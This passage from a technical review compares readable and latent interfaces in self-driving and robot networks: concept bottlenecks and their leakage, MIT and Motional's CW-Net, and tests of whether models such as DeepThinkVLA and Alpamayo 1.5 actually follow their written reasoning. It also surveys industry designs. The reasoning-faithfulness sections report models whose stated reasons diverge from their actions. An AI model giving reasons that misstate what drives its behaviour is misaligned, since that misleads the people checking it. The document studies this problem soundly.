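| path and objects in each sector | 0.71% | 1.00 m |
| path and future features | 1.52% | 1.20 m |
| path and whether the car turns left, turns right or goes straight | 1.99% | 1.60 m |
| all of these, and consistent plans when the grid is rotated | 0.19% | 0.90 m |

Under the same scoring, which differs from that of Weng and colleagues, UniAD reached 0.31% and 1.03 metres with five kinds of 3D label. UAD's closed-loop driving score on a set of long CARLA routes was 71.6, compared with 30.3 for VAD. So the planner doesn't need the standard modules. It benefited greatly from a target that a person can read, which was whether there is an object in a given direction. The future features, which a person can't read, also helped, so a useful target need not be a human concept.

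*DriveTransformer* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual tasks but no longer runs them in a fixed order. UniAD has to be trained in several rounds because untrained early modules would disrupt the later ones, whereas DriveTransformer trains all tasks in one round. At every layer, queries for road users, map elements and the car's own plan draw on one another and on the camera features. The driving score fell from 60.5 to 52.4 when attention between the tasks was removed, and to 54.2 when the extra tasks were removed altogether.

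These results suggest the opposite of the link cuts in *PARA-Drive*, but they come from only ten routes, so the drop in success rate from 30% to 20% in both cases is a difference of one route. The two architectures also differ. PARA-Drive's planner has a shared grid of BEV features that the other tasks have shaped, while DriveTransformer has no such grid, so its planner can benefit from the other tasks' findings mainly through the links.

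Two later networks separate perception and planning less strictly. *MOJITO* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses no perception tasks in training on driving data. It starts from image and lidar networks that other researchers had trained, and lets the tokens for the planned path, the images and the lidar points exchange information in every layer. *Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does train its network, VeteranAD, on boxes and a map. VeteranAD starts from 20 typical paths. For each path, it gathers features near the next point, adjusts that point, and moves on to the one after it.

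| Network | Perception tasks | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | boxes, tracks, map, motion, occupancy | 83.4 |
| PARA-Drive | the same, in parallel | 84.0 |
| MOJITO, sensor tokens cannot draw on the plan | none | 85.7 |
| VeteranAD, all points at once | boxes, map | 88.6 |
| MOJITO | none | 88.9 |
| VeteranAD | boxes, map | 90.2 |

A network without any perception tasks can thus score higher on this test than UniAD and PARA-Drive, and come within 1.3 points of a network that has them. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports scores of 95 for human drivers and 22 for a car that holds its speed and direction.

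Cheng and colleagues' comparison supports the view that MOJITO drives better because the plan can influence perception, although they present it as a way around the information bottleneck between perception and planning. In the version that scored 85.7, the plan could still draw on every sensor token in every layer, so the planner had lost no information. The only change was that the plan could not influence perception. This made perception encapsulated, in Fodor's terms, and lowered the score by 3.2 points.

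VeteranAD gained 1.6 points by letting perception follow the plan step by step. Both results suggest that strictly separating the stages makes driving worse, even when the interface between them doesn't have to be readable. NAVSIM scores may not measure this effect accurately, because each network plans only once per scene and the other road users don't react.

### The best closed-loop systems, with and without perception tasks

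The Bench2Drive leaderboard compares complete systems. The table is based on the comparison Holtz and colleagues compiled in March 2026, with DriveTransformer and VeteranAD added from their own papers. A route counts as a success if the car finishes in time without an infraction. Think2Drive and PDM-lite are the automatic drivers that the networks learned to imitate.

| System | Perception labels in training | Imitated driver | Success |
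|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | boxes, map | Think2Drive | 15.0% |
| UniAD | boxes, map | Think2Drive | 16.4% |
| VeteranAD | boxes, map | Think2Drive | 33.9% |
| DriveTransformer | boxes, map | Think2Drive | 35.0% |
| Hydra-NeXt | none | Think2Drive | 50.0% |
| HiP-AD | boxes, map | Think2Drive | 69.1% |
| BevAD, smaller dataset | boxes | PDM-lite | 55.3% |
| SimLingo | none, but language | PDM-lite | 67.3% |
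| TF++ | boxes, map, segmentation, depth | PDM-lite | 67.3% |
| BridgeDrive | boxes, map, segmentation, depth | PDM-lite | 72.3% |
| BevAD, larger dataset | boxes | PDM-lite | 72.7% |

The number of perception tasks doesn't predict the ranking. TF++ and SimLingo imitated the same driver and had the same success rate, though TF++ learned from four kinds of perception label and SimLingo only from language. BevAD, with one kind of perception label, did about as well as BridgeDrive with four. Extra training routes account for the 17-point difference between the two versions of BevAD, which is larger than the effect of most design choices in this section.

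Still, none of the top systems learned from driving alone. Hydra-NeXt, the only system in the table without any labels, is well behind the leaders, but its training data, sensors and design also differ from theirs. The table also provides little evidence about readability, because an object detector may shape the features during training even though its output may not be used in the decision.

### Readable outputs beside the planner

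Some engineers want readable outputs mainly to check the car. UAD's developers added a 3D object detector to their network so that a separate program could test the planned path for collisions. With the detector, the path error rose from 0.90 to 0.93 metres and collisions from 0.19% to 0.25%. On 6,019 test frames, that is about four more collisions at each point in time. The detector did not improve either measure, and the increases are too small to distinguish from chance.

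PARA-Drive's readable modules can't affect the plan after training, so engineers can switch them off or run them less often than the planner. The shared training did not reduce the modules' quality. Using the same image network as UniAD, PARA-Drive detected objects almost as well and mapped roads slightly better.

The remaining drawback of these modules is the computing they require. With them switched off, PARA-Drive runs 2.8 times as fast as UniAD. When Ji and colleagues removed three modules from UniAD, it made 3.6 decisions per second instead of 2.3 and used 27% less energy per decision. On a car's computer, the delays from running readable modules can cause driving errors, as with the occupancy optimiser, unless the planner runs without waiting for them.

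These outputs do little harm to driving because the planner need not use them, which also means they guarantee little about how it decides. VeteranAD does give its planner a readable number, the distance from each nearby road user's decoded position to the planned point, together with latent features. Without any of this information about road users, its NAVSIM score fell only from 90.2 to 89.4. The planner could still find them in the image and BEV features, so even a readable number that enters the decision may explain little of it.

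### Planning from readable outputs alone

Readable outputs become a bottleneck only if engineers close the other routes to the planner. Weng and colleagues did this in a set of tests by withholding the BEV features from the planner. It received only the route command (left, right or straight) and the output of a single module, either in readable form or as latent queries.

| What the planner receives besides the command | Collisions | Path error | Error after 1 s |
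|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5.88% | 4.66 m | 2.83 m |
| predicted boxes | 0.97% | 1.10 m | 0.34 m |
| readable map | 1.22% | 1.59 m | 0.95 m |
| readable occupancy grid | 1.85% | 3.26 m | 1.96 m |
| latent motion queries | 0.14% | 0.54 m | 0.24 m |
| latent map queries | 0.20% | 0.58 m | 0.28 m |
| latent occupancy queries | 0.38% | 0.78 m | 0.42 m |

Planning from boxes led to seven times as many collisions and twice as much path error as planning from the same module's latent queries. This is the most direct measurement of how much a readable bottleneck worsens driving. With latent motion queries, the planner did as well as with the BEV features.

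However, the two forms don't carry the same content. A planner that received only latent map queries caused hardly any collisions, even though a map shows no vehicles, so those queries must contain much more than the map that the module draws from them. The same is probably true of the motion queries, so the gap of 0.83 percentage points reflects both readability and lost information, and lost information may account for most of it.

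Several of the missing facts would be easy to supply in readable form. The planner that receives boxes lacks the positions of the lanes, and the one that receives a map lacks the positions of other cars. None of the planners receives its own car's speed. The missing speed probably explains much of the 2.83-metre error after one second in the planner that receives only a command, and perhaps some of the 1.96-metre error in the one that receives an occupancy grid. No version combined boxes, map, occupancy and speed, which would still be readable together, and planning from them could lose far less accuracy.

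The errors also grow over the length of the plan. After one second, the planner with boxes had no collisions, and its path was only ten centimetres worse than with latent queries. After three seconds, its collision rate was 3.94%, compared with 0.46% with latent queries. The later errors may matter less in a car that replans several times a second, because it drives only the start of each plan. But a plan that ends in a collision may begin with braking too late, and small errors can build up over a drive. Only a closed-loop test could show which effect is larger, and Weng and colleagues did not run one.

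The simulator offers some indirect evidence that a readable interface can hold enough information for good driving when its contents are complete and correct. PDM-lite, the driver that BevAD, SimLingo and TF++ were trained to imitate, is a program of hand-written rules that plans from readable facts, with direct access to the state of the simulated world. It drives well enough to be used for training the networks near the top of the table. Camera-based perception doesn't provide complete and correct information, however, and a simulator leaves out things that matter on real roads.

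### A narrower interface that nobody can read

A narrower interface can still help when a trained planner falls short of its theoretical best, as BevAD's did. BevAD's bird's-eye-view (BEV) features form a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each a vector of latent numbers. At first the planner could attend to all 10,000 cells. Holtz and colleagues then hid the outer fifth of the grid on each side and merged square patches of cells into single tokens.

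| Tokens the planner receives | Closed-loop success | Open-loop path error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 36% | 1.45 m |
| 100 × 60, sides hidden only during the test | 41% | 1.45 m |
| 100 × 60 | 42% | 1.53 m |
| 50 × 30 | 48% | 1.43 m |
| 25 × 15 | 57% | 1.43 m |
| 20 × 12 | 41% | 1.73 m |

The success rate rose by 21 points as the interface shrank to 375 tokens, while the open-loop error hardly changed. Holtz and colleagues suspect causal confusion. With the full grid, the planner's attention often jumped to distant or hidden places irrelevant to the situation, and this happened less with fewer tokens. The second row supports their explanation, since the planner drove better when the sides were removed from its input during the test, with its weights unchanged. At 240 tokens both measures got much worse, presumably because the patches had become too coarse for planning.

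The gain was much smaller on real camera images. On NAVSIM, merging the patches added 1.0 point and hiding the sides added 0.7. That test is not fully closed-loop, so it may miss the failures that the narrow interface prevents. The best interface width probably also depends on the roads. Holtz and colleagues warn that hiding distant areas may not work on motorways, where a car has to see far ahead.

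These tokens are as unreadable as the grid they replace, so the experiment doesn't show that a list of objects would work as well. It does remove one objection to trying, since a planner can drive better with far less than the full features. The drop at 240 tokens suggests that the useful range may be narrow, and open-loop error would not have shown where that range begins.

BevAD also divides its output into parts that a person can read. Most planners predict where the car will be at each moment, which mixes the choice of path with the choice of speed. BevAD instead predicts a path without times and, separately, a series of speeds. In a version that predicts a single plan, this raised success from 52% to 57% and cut failures caused by bad steering by 70%. In a version that samples from many possible plans, success rose from 56% to 59%, a difference within the variation between runs. Every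 command to the car passes through these two outputs, so they form a readable bottleneck, and adding it didn't lower the success rate in either version. However, the outputs come after the decision and don't explain how the network reached it.

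## Can a layer of named concepts or written reasoning be added without loss, and is it truthful?

A planner that receives object boxes and maps has readable inputs, but an engineer still has to work out which of them made the car brake. She could instead make the network decide from a layer of named outputs, such as "approaching a stopped vehicle", or train it to write out its reasoning before it moves. In both cases the readable part comes before the decision, so it could in principle explain that decision.

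### Deciding from named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the general design. One network, g, turns the input x into a score for each named concept, ĉ = g(x). A second network, f, makes the decision from those scores alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). Each training example needs the input, the true concepts c and the right decision y. With a loss L_C for errors in the concepts and L_Y for errors in the decision, there are three ways to train the pair:

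- **Independent:** g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises L_Y(f(c), y), so f learns from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** g learns in the same way, then f minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y), so f learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** both networks together minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c).

The number λ sets how much weight the concepts get in joint training. At λ = 0, the joint version is an ordinary end-to-end network with one narrow layer.

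Koh and colleagues tested the design on grading arthritis in knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and on identifying 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

| Training | X-ray grading error (root mean square) | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| standard network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
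| concepts as an auxiliary task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on x-rays, where radiologists use the same ten features to assign the grade, so the concept list leaves out little that affects it. On birds, the independent version had an error rate 6.5 points higher than the standard network's. The bottleneck networks needed far fewer x-rays to match the standard network's accuracy, which fits the theory that labelled parts make learning easier.

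Predicting concepts as an auxiliary task gave the best result on birds, but changing a concept output in that network does not change its answer. A bottleneck network computes its answer from the concepts, so a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set the bone spur score to zero and get a new grade. Such corrections raised accuracy substantially.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) trained a concept bottleneck on LIBERO-90, a set of simulated robot manipulation tasks. The bottleneck identified concepts such as "bowl" and "grasped" with 91.9% average accuracy, and the network's predictions of what the robot would observe next looked little worse. Prediction quality is a weaker test than whether the robot completes its task.

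### How extra information leaks through the scores

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose a driving network has a score for "pedestrian ahead" but no concept for a wet road. On empty roads, it could learn to output 0.1 when the road is dry and 0.2 when it is wet, and the planner could learn to slow down above 0.15. Both scores count as "no pedestrian", so the concept is still accurate, and the car drives well in the rain. But an engineer who reads the display cannot tell why the car slowed, and if she resets the score to zero, the car stops slowing for wet roads.

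Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how many bits A reveals about B. A concept leaks information about the decision if

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

In words, the predicted score contains more information about the decision than the true concept does. A score can also leak information about other concepts. In one of their examples, the right answer was "yes" if either of two concepts was present. With λ = 0.01, the score for the first concept resembled the answer more than it resembled the concept. Koh and colleagues used the same low value for their joint bird network, the version that closed most of the gap to the standard network. Leakage may explain part of that improvement, even with a concept accuracy of 97%.

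Missing concepts make leakage worse. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict whether at least two of three unrelated numbers were positive, but provided named concepts for only two of the numbers. They measured AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A network given the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because its two concept scores also carried information about the third number.

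Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even without joint training, which *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) had blamed for it. They trained a network to score images for "is a 4" and "is a 5", froze it, and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using those scores. The images in the second task contained no fours or fives, so the concepts should have been useless. The second network was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score for "is a 4" depends on how much a digit looks like a four, which gives some information about which digit it is.

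Rounding every score to yes or no removes most of this leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding lowered accuracy to about chance on tasks where the concepts were uninformative, as it should. Parisini and colleagues hold that independently trained yes-or-no concepts cannot leak at all. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about the input.

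In driving, rounding also discards uncertainty, as yes-or-no detections do, which can hide a possible pedestrian from the planner. Passing on probabilities avoids that loss but can allow leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is worth keeping. Concept lists for real tasks are almost never complete, so a network without leakage will often perform badly, and its concepts still cannot fully explain the task. He calls leakage benign if the network stays accurate and its decisions still improve when a person corrects its concepts, and he proposes training networks directly to meet both conditions. This standard is reasonable for a radiologist who wants to correct a grade, but an engineer who wants to know why a car braked needs more, because benign leakage still leaves part of the decision unexplained by the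 named concepts.

### A concept layer in a test car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, put a concept layer into a real car. The team comes from MIT and the driverless-car company Motional, and *Nature* published a later version of the paper in September 2026. Their method, CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), modifies a planner that has already been trained to score possible paths and choose one:

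1. The original planner, with its weights frozen, turns the scene into latent features.
2. A new concept classifier turns these features into scores for concepts such as "close to cyclist".
3. A new reward layer uses the concept scores to rate the possible paths, and the car follows the best one.

CW-Net's training uses one loss for the concepts and another for the driving. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team used 130 million labelled scenes and designed CW-Net to mimic the original planner's decisions. Driving metrics changed by less than 1%.

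The planner receives a scene in which other software has already detected and located road users. CW-Net therefore makes a planner interpretable, not a full network from sensors to movement. If perception mistook a pedestrian for a vehicle, as happened before the Tempe crash, the concepts could at best show how the planner reacted to the mistake.

The team used CW-Net in three tests with a safety driver:

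- **Traffic cone.** The car kept stopping near a cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone.
- **Cyclist.** The car stopped for a cyclist, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and the driver became more cautious. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the team had not set up the experimental planner to use that information. A backup braking system had stopped the car.
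- **Parked cars.** The team used a variant in which the concepts run beside the planner and do not affect the path. Its display is closer to a probe than to a bottleneck, so this test is weaker evidence about the cause of the car's behaviour.

Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth case because the displayed concept turned out not to be the cause.

Their preprint also reports a study with 120 people. For the published version, The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes an online study with nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and a separate one with 99 people who passed attention checks. It is unclear whether these 99 were among the preprint's 120. In the published studies, people predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts. That doesn't show that people would prevent more crashes, and the safety drivers needed time to interpret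 the probabilities on the display.

### What a wrong label can explain

In the preprint, the concept classifier had 54% accuracy and 23% precision, so about 77 of every 100 concepts it reported as present were absent. The supplementary results in *Nature* also contain classification errors, according to The Rundown, but the published figures may differ from the preprint's.

Low precision alone can be misleading when a concept is rare. Suppose a cyclist is nearby in 2% of scenes, and the classifier detects 90% of them and gives a false alarm in 6% of the other scenes. Its precision is

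0.02 × 0.90 / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.06) ≈ 23%

But this classifier would be right in 94% of scenes. If the preprint's 54% is also the share of right answers, rarity can't explain the errors.

The cone test shows that a label can be wrong about the road and still be useful. There was no stopped vehicle, yet the label correctly suggested that the car would stop again without the cone. An engineer debugging a planner wants to know what it is reacting to, and precision doesn't measure that.

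It is harder to show that the label describes the planner correctly in the other false alarms. The planner might treat each of them as a stopped vehicle, in which case the car should plan to stop short of a particular place, as it does behind a real vehicle. Or the score might have come to mean something vaguer, such as "reason to slow down", in which case the car may slow down without stopping. Researchers could compare the chosen paths to find out.

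In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the work, Tomov (2026) states that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it and the system can report which one. This is true of the concept scores, since the reward layer uses them to rate the paths, but it is true of the named concepts only if the scores mean what the names suggest. Leakage is a likely explanation for why driving is almost unchanged despite such inaccurate labels. Repeating the driving tests with the scores rounded to yes or no would show how much the car depends on leakage.

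By the working test for legibility, CW-Net's concepts have names and a causal role. Two road tests and the studies with people support their ability to predict behaviour, but nobody has shown that the names account for most of the planner's decisions.

### Robots that write before they move

Written reasoning doesn't need a fixed list of concepts, because a model can mention anything it has words for. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) trained a robot policy to write out, before each movement, its plan, the relevant things it sees and the robot's state. Its success rate was 22 percentage points higher than that of OpenVLA, a similar policy without reasoning, with a familiar camera view and 34 points higher with a new one.

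A version that wrote only about sub-tasks scored 18 points lower than the full method with the familiar view and 16 points lower with the new one. Reasoning about sub-tasks alone therefore added about 4 points with the familiar view and 18 with the new one. The rest of the gain came from text about what the robot sees and where its parts are.

The improvement could come from using the text during the task or from having learned to write it. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) supports the second explanation. It finds that policies that write text and then produce actions one token at a time become brittle, because mistakes in the text and its varying length disrupt the movement. Its own model uses the text mainly as a training target, and kept improving as reasoning data was added. Learning to detect objects as an auxiliary task helps driving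 networks in a similar way. In both cases, the model's decisions don't have to depend on the text or the detected objects.

Some models, such as π0.5, write only a short sub-task, while the action expert also uses latent activations. Others produce visual plans. MolmoAct (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, outputs tokens for depth and a path over the camera image before it outputs a movement, and CoT-VLA predicts future camera images. All of these plans can be tested for truthfulness in the same way, by changing the plan and checking whether the movement changes to match.

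### Does editing the text redirect the robot?

Two groups ran this test on the same 2.9-billion-parameter policy, DeepThinkVLA, and got results that seem to conflict. Throughout a task, the policy repeatedly writes a short text about the scene and the next step, then produces ten small movements.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) replaced object names in the instruction, in the written reasoning or in both. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They used ten tasks set in the same scene, so the camera image doesn't reveal the goal, and ran each combination 600 times.

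| Instruction | Written reasoning | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| correct | the policy's own | none (baseline) |
| correct | wrong object | −20.8 points |
| wrong object | the policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | −85.8 points |
| wrong object | what the policy writes under the correct instruction | −38.0 points |

The correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 lost points, so the text clearly affects the movement. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points. The actual shortfall of 38 points suggests that the instruction also affects the movement without passing through the written reasoning.

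They also cite two results for other policies. In the original work on embodied chain-of-thought, people corrected the written reasoning once per run, which raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. When researchers gave a policy called GraspVLA reasoning that did not match its instruction, it did the task described in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never the one in the instruction.

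Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found that written reasoning had much less influence on actions. They changed only DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text, not its instruction, and ran each version 100 times. The policy succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with true text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. Reversing the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release", also gave 91%. With so few runs, the test could miss effects of up to about 10 percentage points, but reversing every grasp and release should have lowered success by much more than that if the policy followed its text.

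The text had some effect on the policy. Removing it changed the gripper command in 18.6% of the edited ten-step movements, and gibberish changed it in 22.2%, but the changes had no consistent relation to the meaning of the edit.

Karnik and colleagues also compared the text with how the robot's fingers moved. After the policy wrote that it would grasp or release something, the fingers moved that way 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and moved less than 2 millimetres 76.1% of the time. The robot probably follows more than 9% of its stated intentions, because the policy may write "grasp the bowl" while the arm is still on its way or when the gripper has already closed. This mistiming doesn't easily explain why opposite movements were more common than matching ones.

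The two sets of results are consistent if DeepThinkVLA uses its text to identify an object but not to decide when to close the gripper. Trinh and colleagues changed which object the text named in a scene where only words determined the goal. Karnik and colleagues gave the policy a correct instruction, which already identified the object, and success stayed at 87% when they reversed the object claims. Trinh and colleagues also found that wrong text did little harm on tasks where the scene limits the possible goals.

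So a person can't rely on this text to check the next movement. Karnik and colleagues also built TRUST, a tool that detects and corrects faulty reasoning while a policy is writing it. A second model estimates, word by word, whether the text will be correct and steers the policy towards better words. The accuracy of statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success over 1,509 runs went from 78.9% to 78.3%. In those runs, 68 failures became successes and 77 successes became failures.

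### Does a car follow its written reasoning?

The same tool had more effect on Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's 10-billion-parameter driving model, which writes a short reason before it plans a path. In one scene, the model wrote that it would speed up because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When Karnik and colleagues replaced this with a correct sentence about stopping for the arrow, the planned path slowed towards a stop.

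TRUST raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model. The researchers then ran 888 recorded scenes in a closed-loop simulator and reported separate results for the 300 in which the unmodified model had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded human path.

| Scenes | Collisions, unmodified | Collisions, text corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 300 difficult | 46 (15.3%) | 32 (10.7%) |
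| 588 others | 98 (16.7%) | 104 (17.7%) |
| all 888 | 144 (16.2%) | 136 (15.3%) |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. The drop in the difficult scenes is statistically significant, but the drop over all scenes is not, and the other 588 scenes had slightly more collisions than before. The researchers chose the difficult scenes because the unmodified model had done badly in them, so if runs vary by chance, a second attempt should go better even without any correction. A comparison method that wrote four versions of the text and chose the best one left collisions in these scenes at 15.3%, which suggests that chance does not fully explain the drop.

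Braking gives more direct evidence. With TRUST, statements about slowing or stopping in the difficult scenes rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total loss of speed after such statements rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. The loss per statement therefore grew by about a quarter, so the link between the statements and actual braking didn't weaken as the statements became more common.

Other tests give conflicting results on how closely the same model follows its text. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, changed the written reasoning of three driving models. Alpamayo 1.5's text strongly influenced its path, though the extent depended on how visually prominent the relevant things were. ORION's text matched its driving best but had no causal effect on it, so a person who only compared text with driving would have trusted the wrong model.

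*CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons for the same scene, and its path did not change. Because this was a single scene, it shows only that the text sometimes has no influence. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tested four driving models and found that changing the meaning of the text moved the path much less than blanking the cameras did. That comparison is extreme, since even a planner that used its text properly would need to see the road. Together, the results suggest that Alpamayo 1.5 uses its text in some scenes, perhaps mainly when the image leaves more than one reasonable choice.

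A driving model can also contradict its own text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving*, describe models that write "change lane to the left" and then plan to stay in the lane. Their model, LinkVLA, represents words and road positions as tokens in one shared vocabulary and also learns the reverse task of describing a given path in words. They report that it follows instructions better and drives better in closed loop. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the same mismatch in robots a faithfulness gap. Its method chooses, while the robot is running, a possible action that fits the written plan.

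Linking text more closely to movement doesn't guarantee that the text describes the road accurately. In *CausalDriveBench*, general-purpose models answered questions about causes in driving scenes 18 points more accurately, on average, than models trained to drive. Two of the driving models shared a base model but differed by 9 points, which *CausalDriveBench* attributes to the rewards used in training. Rewards reduced accuracy most when they tied the reasoning to familiar driving paths, and least when they graded the answers separately. A model trained to make its reasons fit its path may learn to justify the path instead of describing the road accurately.

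### The delay from writing and checking

Writing out reasoning takes time that a moving car may not have. With TRUST, Alpamayo 1.5 needed 2.27 seconds per decision on an H100, a data-centre processor. Karnik and colleagues report that TRUST adds about 81% to the decision time, so the model alone needs about 1.3 seconds to write its reason and plan a path. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 17 metres in that time, and about 32 metres with TRUST. DeepThinkVLA with TRUST took 4.4 seconds per decision on an older processor, but such a delay is less of a problem for a robot arm at a table than for a car.

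These figures don't separate the time spent generating the text from the time spent generating the path. Part of the delay can come from producing the path one point at a time. LinkVLA first predicts where the path ends, draws a straight line to that point and then refines all the points at once, which cuts the time to generate the path by 86%. Written reasoning is harder to speed up this way because each word depends on the ones before it. Engineers can train a model with written reasoning and have it skip writing it out while driving, but then the driver has no text to read.

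## What have the builders of deployed systems chosen, and what does that show?

Companies that put self-driving systems on public roads have had to choose a design without conclusive experimental evidence. They describe their choices mainly in blog posts, talks and interviews, which also promote the product. These sources give little technical detail, but enough to compare the choices.

| Company | Parts a person can read | Does the planner rely on them alone? | Separate check on the plan |
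|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | objects, their attributes, road layout | no, it also receives latent features | yes, it can block a path |
| GM | tracked objects, map | no, it also receives latent features | yes, limits on the path |
| Tesla | objects, 3D space, signals, lanes, reasons in words | no, engineers can detach them | not described |
| Wayve | a "safety map" of the traffic situation | not stated | not stated |
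| Mobileye | a full description of the scene | apparently, in the main system | yes, formal rules and a "guardian" |

### Readable objects beside latent features

Waymo used to run many small models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to detect when a light turned green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says this "modular spaghetti" became impossible to maintain as the service grew. The company also rejects a single black-box model.

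Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the replacement, a large model whose parts train together and pass latent features to one another. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in readable form. The planner receives the latent features as well, so it is not limited to the readable data. Waymo uses the readable data to check plans while the car drives, to run simulations efficiently and to grade the car's behaviour during training.

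A separate validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block a path that breaks them. So it can stop the car from driving into a detected pedestrian even if nobody knows why the network proposed that path.

Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but in the 2025 description the model that produces the plans also supplies the objects and signals used to validate them. Suppose one in ten dangerous plans arises because this shared perception missed an object. If the validation layer has no detector of its own, it can't catch those plans, so it could reduce dangerous plans by at most a factor of ten. The layer also uses AI, so engineers may not be able to read all of its decisions.

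GM has published a similar design. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, explains that GM's planner receives both tracked objects and latent features, while guardrails limit the final path to drivable space and safe distances. Engineers also use the readable outputs in training to penalise collisions and departures from the road. Agarwal, who directs GM's work on onboard autonomy, expects this structure to make faults easier to trace and to achieve good performance with less data, but gives no measurements. The VeteranAD experiment is a reason for caution about tracing faults, because that planner drove almost as well without its readable position inputs.

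### One network with detachable outputs

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, describes a single network that turns camera video, sound, navigation instructions and the car's motion into steering and acceleration. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he argues that driving does not divide cleanly into stages. He gives the example of a flock of chickens at the roadside. To tell whether they mean to cross, the car has to track how their legs move, and a pipeline of separate stages would need a chicken-leg detector to pass that information on.

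The network can still produce many readable outputs. *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解*, from the Chinese outlet 天天值得买 (2026), lists 3D occupancy, road users, traffic signals, lane meanings, speed limits and reasoning in ordinary language. Engineers can use these to check whether the network understood a scene and whether its stated reasoning fits its action. But Elluswamy says engineers can attach the reasoning during training and detach it when the car drives, partly because writing it all out would take too long. The car can therefore make decisions without it.

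Elluswamy also gives a reason to train such outputs even if nobody looks at them. Seven cameras recording 36 frames a second, with 5 million pixels per frame and 30 seconds of history, produce about 1.5 billion patches of 5 by 5 pixels. He rounds the total input to two billion tokens, which the network has to reduce to two numbers. With so much input, the network can easily learn a coincidence, as in the brake-light example. He says learning to reconstruct the 3D scene helps it connect the right pixels with the right vehicle. PARA-Drive and UAD measured this auxiliary-task benefit, but Tesla has not published a comparable test in these talks.

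Tesla's onboard hardware has two computers that check each other, and one can take over if the other fails. If both run the same network, this redundancy does little to protect against a bad plan, since both would presumably produce the same one.

Wayve, a London company that licenses its software to carmakers, also trains one large network. Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that the network produces a "safety map" of the traffic situation and identifies safe paths. It is unclear whether this map can overrule the rest of the network or is only another output. Nissan plans to sell a van with Wayve's system but is still assessing it. Nissan's technology chief called the system the most advanced but found it difficult to see how it makes decisions.

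Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, disputes that this is a serious obstacle. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he says that engineers now have good tools for understanding such networks, and that it is naive to expect to trace a complex machine's action to one line of code. Engineers do need to know which change will prevent a fault from recurring, though few need to trace it to a single line. The Tempe investigators could identify such a change even though several rules had contributed to the crash.

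Kendall also says that attempts to combine rules with a learned system often get "the worst of both worlds". Yet he wants an architecture that is "functionally safe" by design, because more data alone won't remove every error. He doesn't explain in the interview what provides that safety if hard constraints don't.

### Mobileye's readable scene description

Mobileye, whose leaders also wrote the theoretical case for readable modules, has gone furthest towards a readable interface. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, which teams refine independently. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz write in the company's slides, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, that the system "must output Sensing State", a description of the scene including each object's type, position, speed and size.

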